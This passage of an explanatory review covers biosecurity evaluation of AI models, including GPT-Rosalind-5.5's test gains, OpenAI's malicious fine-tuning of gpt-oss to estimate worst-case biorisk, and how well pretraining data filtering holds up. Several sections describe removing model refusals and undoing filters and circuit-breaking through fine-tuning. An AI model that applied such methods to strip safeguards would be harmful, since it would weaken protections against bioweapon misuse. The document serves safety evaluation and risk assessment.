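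As one would expect, the largest gains in the two tables were on tests of a similar skill. Labwork Bench and TroubleshootingBench both concern what happens when a step in a laboratory procedure changes or goes wrong. OpenAI counts this skill as a benefit in one test and tracks it as a risk in the other. It's hard to see how a developer could improve a model's advice on failed experiments in general without also helping anyone who wants to run a harmful one.

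The ProtocolQA result doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the test measures a similar skill and the model's score did not rise. The extra training may have improved the model's grasp of unwritten laboratory knowledge and little else. A gain on the unpublished test but not on the public one is evidence against memorisation, though OpenAI has not published enough to settle the question.

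### What caused the gain?

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on more biology and also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still declines malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Either change could raise the model's test scores.

To see how much refusals could matter, suppose that GPT-5.5 declined a share $r$ of the TroubleshootingBench questions, that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 declined none, and that both were equally good at the questions they answered. Then

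$$(1-r) \times 53.3 = 44.1, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.17$$

If GPT-5.5 refused 17 per cent of the questions, GPT-Rosalind-5.5's whole gain could come from greater willingness to answer. That refusal rate may be unrealistically high for a test about ordinary laboratory procedures, but OpenAI gives no rate for either model. On the biorisk knowledge test, a refusal rate of under 4 per cent would be enough to explain the gain. This explanation is quite plausible for that test, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models refuse some of the questions or answer them only in part. The company calculated a second score for GPT-5.5 that counts every such response as correct, but it does not say how it handled these responses when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

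Refusal rates on biology tests can be far higher than 17 per cent. In one round of pre-release testing by SecureBio, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on some tests. On the questions they answered, both outscored the new model SecureBio was assessing.

Separating the two changes would take four models, and OpenAI has published results for two of them:

| | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
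|---|---|---|
| **No extra biology training** | GPT-5.5 | No published scores on these tests |
| **Extra biology training** | No published scores | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |

The comparison is between diagonally opposite cells of the table, so it mixes the effects of both changes. Filling in the top right-hand cell would give a much better estimate of the effect of the biology training. This would not have required an unusual new model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a version with reduced refusals to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested whether it could help biology experts in national security scenarios. SecureBio later made the right kind of comparison when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards.

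Even with all four models, the cause would remain somewhat uncertain. Further training can make a model more persistent or better at using software, which would help on biology tests without adding knowledge of biology. A useful control would be a copy of GPT-5.5 given the same amount of extra training in another field, such as materials science. If that copy gained five points on TroubleshootingBench, the biology data could explain only about four of the nine points.

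GPT-5.5 Pro is a different sort of control because it uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with more computing but no extra biology training. The additional computing raised the TroubleshootingBench score by 5.5 points, more than half of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain, and improved biorisk knowledge slightly more than the biology training did. A person who wants better answers may therefore be able to get much of the improvement by paying for more computing, without a specialised model. But OpenAI did not report what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could do with ten times the computing. The two improvements might add up, in which case the published scores understate what the specialised model can do.

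OpenAI expected GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to trail GPT-5.5 Pro in some areas, partly because it had not specifically trained the new model on virology or on creating biological threats. The flat virology score is consistent with that explanation and suggests that general life-science training does not automatically improve every dangerous skill. This is limited reassurance, because the training data may still have included some virology. A company developing vaccines would also have good reason to train a model specifically on viruses, and the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 result is no basis for predicting the effect of that training.

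For a scientist with access, the change in the model's willingness to answer may matter more than the change in its ability. When SecureBio's experts questioned early versions of GPT-5.5, the model gave brief, general answers to high-risk requests and regularly redirected dual-use questions to safer topics. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by contrast, to answer sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on vetting customers to prevent misuse.

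General models also keep improving. On 26 June 2026, about three weeks after the release of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its next flagship model. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, it scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had tested before, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A developer that never made a biology model would still have to deal with rising scores on these tests. This weakens the case for treating specialised training as the main source of risk, at least for knowledge and advice.

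### Specialised tools and protein design

Designing proteins or DNA is a separate matter, because some tools are built only for that work and can be used instead of language models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based partly on expert interviews, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general biological models on specific tasks. For example, a November 2025 comparison in *Nature Communications* found that general-purpose DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be and at identifying the mutations that change its activity.

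The large models also struggle with cases that differ a lot from their training data. Teran adds that fine-tuning may help them match specialised tools. If it does, a general biological model could become a good starting point for many narrow tools, and knowing how the original model performs would not be enough to judge the risk from the versions fine-tuned from it.

Narrow training has already produced some striking results in medicine. In 2025, OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, a company that studies ageing, on a protein model called GPT-4b micro. They used it to redesign proteins that return ordinary cells to a state resembling stem cells. In laboratory tests, the new proteins produced more than 50 times as much activity in certain stem-cell marker genes as the natural versions, according to OpenAI's results as quoted by oskarpearson in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model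 That Achieves 50x Improvement*. The comparison is with natural proteins, so it does not show how the model would fare against another design tool. The result is still valuable evidence because it comes from real cells. OpenAI itself cautions that tests of protein models done purely on a computer are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether higher scores make a model more useful in practice.

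General language models are now doing some of this work too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. It also reported laboratory evidence that the designs attached to their intended targets, for five different targets. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking the one good design from five near-copies, so this doesn't contradict GPT-Rosalind-5.5's very low score in June. But it makes that score less reassuring as a guide to newer models. By October, when OpenAI published its risk results for GPT-Rosalind-6, it had dropped both the protein-picking test and the DNA design test and added four others, including one on predicting what a protein does.

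## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned its open model for the worst case?

OpenAI can test GPT-Rosalind in the form its customers will use, but other people can modify an open-weight model after its release, and one of their versions may be the most dangerous. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight language models it released in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in the areas of biology that matter for misuse and tested it. They ran a parallel experiment on hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the modified copies.

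### Why test a modified version?

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

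The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the historical response to this problem was to ignore it. Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards, and many could not. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the concern is the few who are highly motivated, and that developers can learn little about them from how an average user behaves.

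Wallace and colleagues considered two changes that an attacker might make. One is to train the model to stop refusing. They could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while the model kept its scores on general tests. The other is to make the model better at the dangerous subject itself, which they note could also happen without bad intent, as a by-product of fine-tuning for ordinary science.

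### The imagined attacker

OpenAI's researchers assumed an adversary who knows machine learning well, can gather relevant data, and has strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget. This adversary could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers did the fine-tuning themselves with the company's most effective methods, so most real attackers at the time would probably have got less out of the model.

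Assuming such a capable adversary makes sense even though OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, because the person who modifies a model and the person who uses it can be different people. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them, because a well-resourced group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

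A worst-case estimate can also become outdated. OpenAI used the best methods it had in the summer of 2025, and people can apply newer methods to the same weights. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss as methods improve, but it can't withdraw the model if the result changes.

### The comparison models

A score for the modified model means little without something to compare it with. OpenAI used human experts and two groups of AI models.

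Among closed models, the researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold for biology. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Outsiders could not use it, but it gave a generous estimate of what an attacker could get from the public o3 by bypassing its refusals. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than this version of o3, OpenAI had a reason to place the modified model below High as well.

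The open-weight rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. OpenAI tested them without fine-tuning. Anyone could download these models, so OpenAI could use the comparison to estimate how much gpt-oss would add to what an attacker could already get. The answer depended partly on timing, because OpenAI at first focused on DeepSeek R1 and the other two models came out during the work.

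### The results in biology

The table below shows how the modified gpt-oss-120b did on OpenAI's internal biology tests. The comparisons with other models come from Wallace and colleagues, and most of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which the company published with the weights.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
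|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus answer (80%) |
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) and the consensus (54%) |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three | Above the baseline of about 20% |
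| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | Lower | Clearly higher than all three | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |

The single point in gpt-oss's favour should carry little weight, because the paper's figures come from a near-final version of the model. In the model card, which uses the released version, o3 leads on that test too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that when gpt-oss came out, the best models on the tacit knowledge test, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

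However, the modified model scored below the experts on both tests of protocol debugging, even though the researchers had specifically tried to improve this skill. That serious attempt makes the result stronger evidence than a low score from an unmodified model, but it is still only evidence about written answers. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss works only with text, which limits its use for laboratory problems that somebody has to see.

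SecureBio ran four further tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced research problems. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In its broader assessment, which also included manual testing by experts, SecureBio rated the modified model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. These findings are compatible because a model can match another on exam questions and still be less dependable over a long piece of work.

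OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that the modified model had not reached High in biology. The modified model also remained below o3 in the hacking experiment.

### How much of the gain was new ability?

Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer, most obviously on the long-form questions, where the score rose from zero. The released model seldom refused on OpenAI's other biology tests, so refusals cannot explain much of any improvement there.

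The study included a version of the model with its refusals removed but no extra biology training, so the researchers could separate the effects of removing refusals and of training on biology. OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 did not include such a version.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to web access and to the model no longer refusing requests. This suggests that the model gained less biological knowledge than its higher scores might imply. But a better answer helps the user whether the model remembered the information or looked it up.

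The researchers also had the modified model answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores any further. Other methods might have done better, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full capability, partly because their collection of relevant data was small and incomplete. OpenAI had also filtered some biology data out of gpt-oss's pretraining, and the researchers could not rule out that restoring it would produce further gains.

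### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI's case for release rested on two standards. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses judged against a fixed limit, whatever else is available. Marginal risk, the standard behind Ion Stoica's doubts about restricting American developers, counts only what the model adds. With test scores standing in for danger, the two comparisons are

$$\text{absolute: } s_{\text{new}} - T \qquad\qquad \text{marginal: } s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}}$$

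where $s_{\text{new}}$ is the worst-case score of the new model, $T$ is the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release and $s_{\text{best}}$ is the best score among models that people can already download.

OpenAI considered both whether gpt-oss reached the High capability threshold and how much it added to what existing open-weight models could do. It stayed below High, and on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have kept very little from an attacker, while preventing legitimate users from using it at all.

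This argument is reasonable, but the comparison measured only scores. The researchers note that models can differ in other ways that matter, such as how easy they are to run or how often they make things up. An attacker might prefer one model over another with the same score because it invents fewer facts.

### Were the rivals treated fairly?

OpenAI's experts made gpt-oss as capable as they could, then compared it with unmodified rival models. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss web access in its internal tests, while the three main rivals had none. At first glance, these differences look like a serious flaw in the comparison.

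For the marginal argument, though, the flaw mostly works against OpenAI. Write $s_{\text{best}}^{*}$ for the score that the best rival would have reached after equally determined fine-tuning. An attacker who fails to improve a model can always go back to the original, so $s_{\text{best}}^{*}$ is at least as high as $s_{\text{best}}$, and

$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}}^{*} \;\le\; s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{best}}$$

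The gap OpenAI measured is therefore an upper limit on the gap between the models' worst cases, apart from noise in the scores. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that the differences in set-up mostly favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still came out ahead was probably more capable.

The missing tests are a bigger problem for judging absolute risk, because the study did not measure how dangerous DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 could become after determined fine-tuning. If one of them could already pass the High threshold, gpt-oss would have added little risk, but only because the existing risk was higher than the published scores suggested. A comparison with unmodified rivals can't distinguish that situation from one in which all the open-weight models are fairly safe.

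Another problem with the marginal standard is that the baseline moves. SecureBio's assessment found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1. By the time OpenAI made its decision, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had appeared, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Under the marginal standard, these rival releases made gpt-oss easier to justify although its abilities had not changed, and they would have done so even if they made the world more dangerous.

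### Risk in small steps

Once gpt-oss was available to everyone, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. This is how a marginal standard can let risk build up. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores up to $\delta$ points above the best one available. After $n$ releases, the best score can be as high as

$$s_{\text{best}} + n\delta$$

which will eventually pass any limit. If the best available model scores 39 per cent, the limit is 54 per cent and each release adds 3 points, the fifth release reaches the limit. No developer along the way has added more than 3 points.

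Noise makes this more likely. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to be sure that two models are comparable. A developer who ignores differences within the noise may therefore allow steps of that size without noticing. The TroubleshootingBench comparison used only 52 questions, one for each protocol, and a score of 30 per cent on 52 questions has a standard error of more than six points.

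The OpenAI researchers raised this objection themselves and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, to avoid a series of releases that reaches High or Critical without any one clear jump. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review periodically whether the total growth in capability should change the threshold for release. A fixed limit solves the problem in principle, because the developer of the fifth model could not release it, however little it added. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached the limit unless someone publishes the limit.

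### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review how it was carrying out the experiments. METR's main unresolved concern was that OpenAI had not published its limit. METR published its account in October 2025.

The review was limited to recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss. It first saw an early draft of the paper with preliminary results for a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its published account. According to METR, this arrangement did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

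METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 of them as highly urgent. By OpenAI's count, it adopted 9 of the 17; METR's own table adds up to 8. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. (Two other reviewers, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, brought the total number of recommendations to 22, of which OpenAI says it acted on 11.)

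In response to the review, OpenAI tried harder to improve the model's protocol debugging, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. It also replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models.

METR focused much of its attention on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. o3 was close to the High threshold, and its result on this test appeared to be what kept it from a High rating. If so, the argument that a modified gpt-oss was safe enough to release also depended heavily on ProtocolQA. One reviewer suggested dropping the test from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a unique safety signal.

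The partly addressed recommendation asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that the decision was holistic, based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels it had set before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

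Later results make this omission look more important. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High even though it still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, so a model can evidently get that rating without passing that test. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since GPT-5.5 did much better on other tests. But outsiders can't tell from the published material how close the modified gpt-oss came to the High threshold.

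METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model did not cover a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. Such a company might have no wish to cause harm but have more relevant data than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR was not asked to consider whether gpt-oss would be safe in that case.

### Open-weight models since then

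The finding that a modified gpt-oss stayed below o3 is now mainly of historical interest, because open-weight models are much more capable than they were in August 2025. On text-only virology questions, o3 got twice the experts' score, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 has since got about 2.7 times the experts' score on a revised version of the test, without being fine-tuned for it.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggest something similar. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from July 2026, puts the lag at around four months, the lower end of the range that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for hacking. Even if the lag in biology were a full year, open-weight models would by now have caught up with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI began treating as High in July 2025. A developer at the open-weight frontier could then no longer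 use the absolute half of the argument for releasing gpt-oss, only the marginal half.

Refusals would not compensate for the difference. In SecureBio's tests of 52 models, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology requests, even with its safeguards intact.

There is little public evidence that worst-case fine-tuning has become routine among developers in 2026. The clearest support for the practice comes from Tse and colleagues, who call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, helped write their framework. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. The framework recommends what developers should do but does not report a repeat of OpenAI's experiment on a GLM model.

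Other developers disclose less. Zhang surveyed the safety policies that 12 AI companies had published by April 2026 and found that most of the companies that described the attackers they worry about build closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such description. They may test privately, but a developer that hasn't described an attacker has no clear way to decide how much fine-tuning a worst-case test should include.

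Some developers now leave time for outside testing before they publish the weights. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered the model as a hosted service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested the model between those dates, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their assessment covered hacking but not biology. The 11 days between the launch and the planned release of the weights were fewer than the 14 business days that OpenAI had allowed for carrying out each of METR's suggestions.

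## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data hold up?

Data filtering, which leaves selected material out of the pretraining data, looks like a more lasting safeguard for open-weight models than refusals. An attacker who trains away a model's refusals gains little if the model never learned the material.

A filter has to lower the unwanted ability, preserve the model's other abilities and remain effective after further training. The cleanest way to check is to train two models identically, except for leaving the filtered material out of one model's data, but that means paying for pretraining twice. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, says most academics and nonprofits can't afford this. Large companies have the money, and Biderman says they could do it, but they disclose little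 about their pretraining, so it is unclear whether they do.

### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public experiment on language models comes from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data with most of the documents on dual-use biology removed. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and the stricter filter removed all of them, about 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. For the last phase of training, the researchers also tried a milder filter, in which a small AI model checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This checking used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training itself.

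The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46 per cent on the test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

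In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model. Circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, lowered scores further. Outside biology, the researchers saw no net loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

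When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology text to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Circuit-breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on contracts could therefore weaken a safeguard like circuit-breaking without meaning to.

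Ten times a small amount of fine-tuning may still be a small amount, though. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do a little fine-tuning can probably do a lot more at little extra expense. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, because experts have to find or write it. Nobody has measured how much expert effort an attacker would need.

The researchers also found that no amount of filtering would stop a model from using information in its prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Filtering removes facts from what a model learns, but the model can still read and use a fact that someone supplies or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit-breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's handling of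 the subject itself, not only with what it remembers. The two safeguards partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous information doesn't need a model to find it. This is a fair reply when the question has a short, written answer. It is weaker when the hard part is finding, comparing and interpreting many sources, because current AI agents can do that. Web access and the lack of refusals also accounted for most of the improvement in the modified gpt-oss, and filtering the training data changes neither of them.

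O'Brien and colleagues also added misleading documents about biological threats to the last phase of training, because they suspected that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

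Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers who filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or compliance with bad requests from almost anywhere in its training data, whereas a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. If so, filtering is a poor way to control whether a model complies with harmful requests.

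All of this evidence comes from small models that answer text questions. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, only a little above the score from always choosing the longest answer. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of factual knowledge out of a small model. The researchers did not test laboratory troubleshooting or the use of biological tools.

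### Why did halving gpt-oss's biology data do so little?

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. When it pretrained gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related data sets roughly in half, but this made no visible difference to the model's performance in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performed about as well on general tests. OpenAI had not made the same cuts for o4-mini, so they expected it to be better at biology. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

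The likeliest reason is that half of a large amount is still a large amount. In a deliberately simple picture of learning, suppose that a fact appears in $n$ documents and that each one has a chance $p$ of teaching it to the model. The chance that the model learns the fact is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 100 documents and a 5 per cent chance each time, removal has these effects:

| Share of the documents removed | Documents left | Chance that the model learns the fact |
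|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% |
| Half | 50 | 92% |
| 90% | 10 | 40% |
| 99% | 1 | 5% |

Real training is messier than this, but the same should hold for any fact that many documents repeat. Removing half of those documents hardly matters, and a filter has to catch nearly all of them before the model's knowledge drops much. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, while OpenAI's reduction kept about half of the documents.

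The comparison was also much rougher. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data and safeguards, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways. Such differences could easily hide a loss of a few points in biology. OpenAI had also used a filter it built for GPT-4o to remove material on hazardous biosecurity topics from gpt-oss's data. The comparison was about the halved data sets and does not separately estimate that filter's effect.

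Differences between the tests may also matter. WMDP-Bio mostly measures recall of facts, while some of OpenAI's biology tests require troubleshooting, where a model that reasons well can partly make up for missing facts.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. This is evidence against the idea that filtering did less for gpt-oss than for a model with 6.9 billion parameters because larger models are better at working out what a filter has removed. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b, and the trend may not continue that far. They also reduced the side effects of filtering by removing individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents.

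Wallace and colleagues also conclude that because the missing biology data made so little difference, an attacker who put it back would probably not gain much quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for OpenAI, but only because the reduction had provided little protection.

Anthropic's experiment falls between the other two. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained matched pairs of models, with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, and guessing would give 25. The share of the above-chance score that survived was

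$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

so the filter removed a third of the measurable knowledge and left two-thirds. The model had little to lose, because even without the filter it scored less than nine points above chance. At the same setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests, including one on ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects they thought most likely to suffer.

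Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to judge a filter before using it. One method of spotting harmful documents did best on a test set that an AI model had written. But when they added this method to their main filter as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on harmful knowledge rose slightly. The test documents probably did not resemble real pretraining data closely enough. They did not test whether fine-tuning could undo the filter's effect, and left that question for later work.

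### Protein models

Filtering matters even more for biological models, because few of them can refuse dangerous requests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that when developers add a safeguard to these models, filtering is one of the more common choices. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants and animals, including people.

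In October 2026, researchers from the AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere published a systematic test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. They then gave the models three kinds of task: filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting how mutations change what a protein does, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

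At every model size, the filter made the models worse at filling in viral sequences but left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. On the folding task, the two largest filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins than unfiltered models of the same size.

The filter's effect also grew with model size. On the mutation task, Maiwald and colleagues scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

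| Proteins | Rise without filtering | Rise with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained nearly as much from greater size as the unfiltered models did, but on viral proteins they gained only about 36 per cent as much. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins therefore widens with size. Larger filtered models still do somewhat better than smaller ones on this measure, so a developer who wants to keep an ability below a fixed level can't assume that the same filter will be enough for the next, larger model.

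The effect also varied a lot between virus families. One family accounted for most of the average drop, and the mutation scores for some others hardly moved. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less time than the original developers of this type of model did. They suspect longer training would increase the effect of filtering. They stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins and that nobody has a reliable way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

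Later fine-tuning restored almost all of the performance that filtering had removed. AISI's own summary of the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, an earlier study of DNA models, similarly concluded that filtering is hard to rely on as the only safeguard.

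These findings conflict less with Deep Ignorance than they may seem to, because the two studies used different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that had barely lasted, and filtering held up much better. Maiwald and colleagues used a harder standard, testing whether a filtered model stays less capable than an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Filtering can outperform the other safeguards and still fail to stop a determined person.

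### Who can get the data and the model?

Material filtered out of a model's training data still exists elsewhere, since the developer had to have it to remove it. The protection depends on how hard it is for others to obtain that material and combine it with the model. If the material is easy to find, the filter mostly stops people who lack the skill or patience to use it. If only a few laboratories hold it, the filter could stop nearly everyone outside them.

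Maiwald and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. When they removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse at those groups but stayed about as good at the rest. The models needed data on a particular group to become good at it, and data on related groups did not readily substitute for it. This strengthens the case for restricting a few data sets as well as filtering them.

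*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that filtering the training data of biological models slows or deters misuse but does not block it. It also warns that language models could help people remove the safeguards from biological models. A filter that works today because few people have the skills to undo it may work less well as AI agents take over more of the technical work.

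The developer of a hosted model controls fine-tuning, so it matters less whether filtering withstands it. Filtering can still limit the damage if someone tricks the model into answering or steals the weights. But a hosted model usually has many legitimate users, including vaccine researchers, and filtering takes the knowledge away from all of them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the gap they found to get around this. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

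Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a "blunt instrument", because a company that wants one version of a model with advanced virology and another without it has to train both. The article describes work with the research company AE Studio on a method that needs only one training run. The model stores what it learns about each sensitive subject in a separate block of weights, which the developer can delete or keep. With four blocks, a single run gives 16 possible versions. In tests on models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a block worked about as well as never training on the subject. Training the knowledge back in was also about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never been trained on it.

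Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and says it may never do so. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do real work. Anyone who downloaded a model with a sensitive block still in its weights would also get the knowledge in that block, so the method helps with open release only if the developer deletes the block first.

Neither method can do much about knowledge that has no clear boundary. Much of what someone would need to know to misuse biology is ordinary biology. A narrow filter leaves it in, and a filter broad enough to remove it would make the model of little use to biologists. Viral proteins are fairly easy to filter out because databases record which organism a protein comes from, but there is no such label for the judgement a virologist uses to work out why an experiment failed.

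### Filtering as one layer

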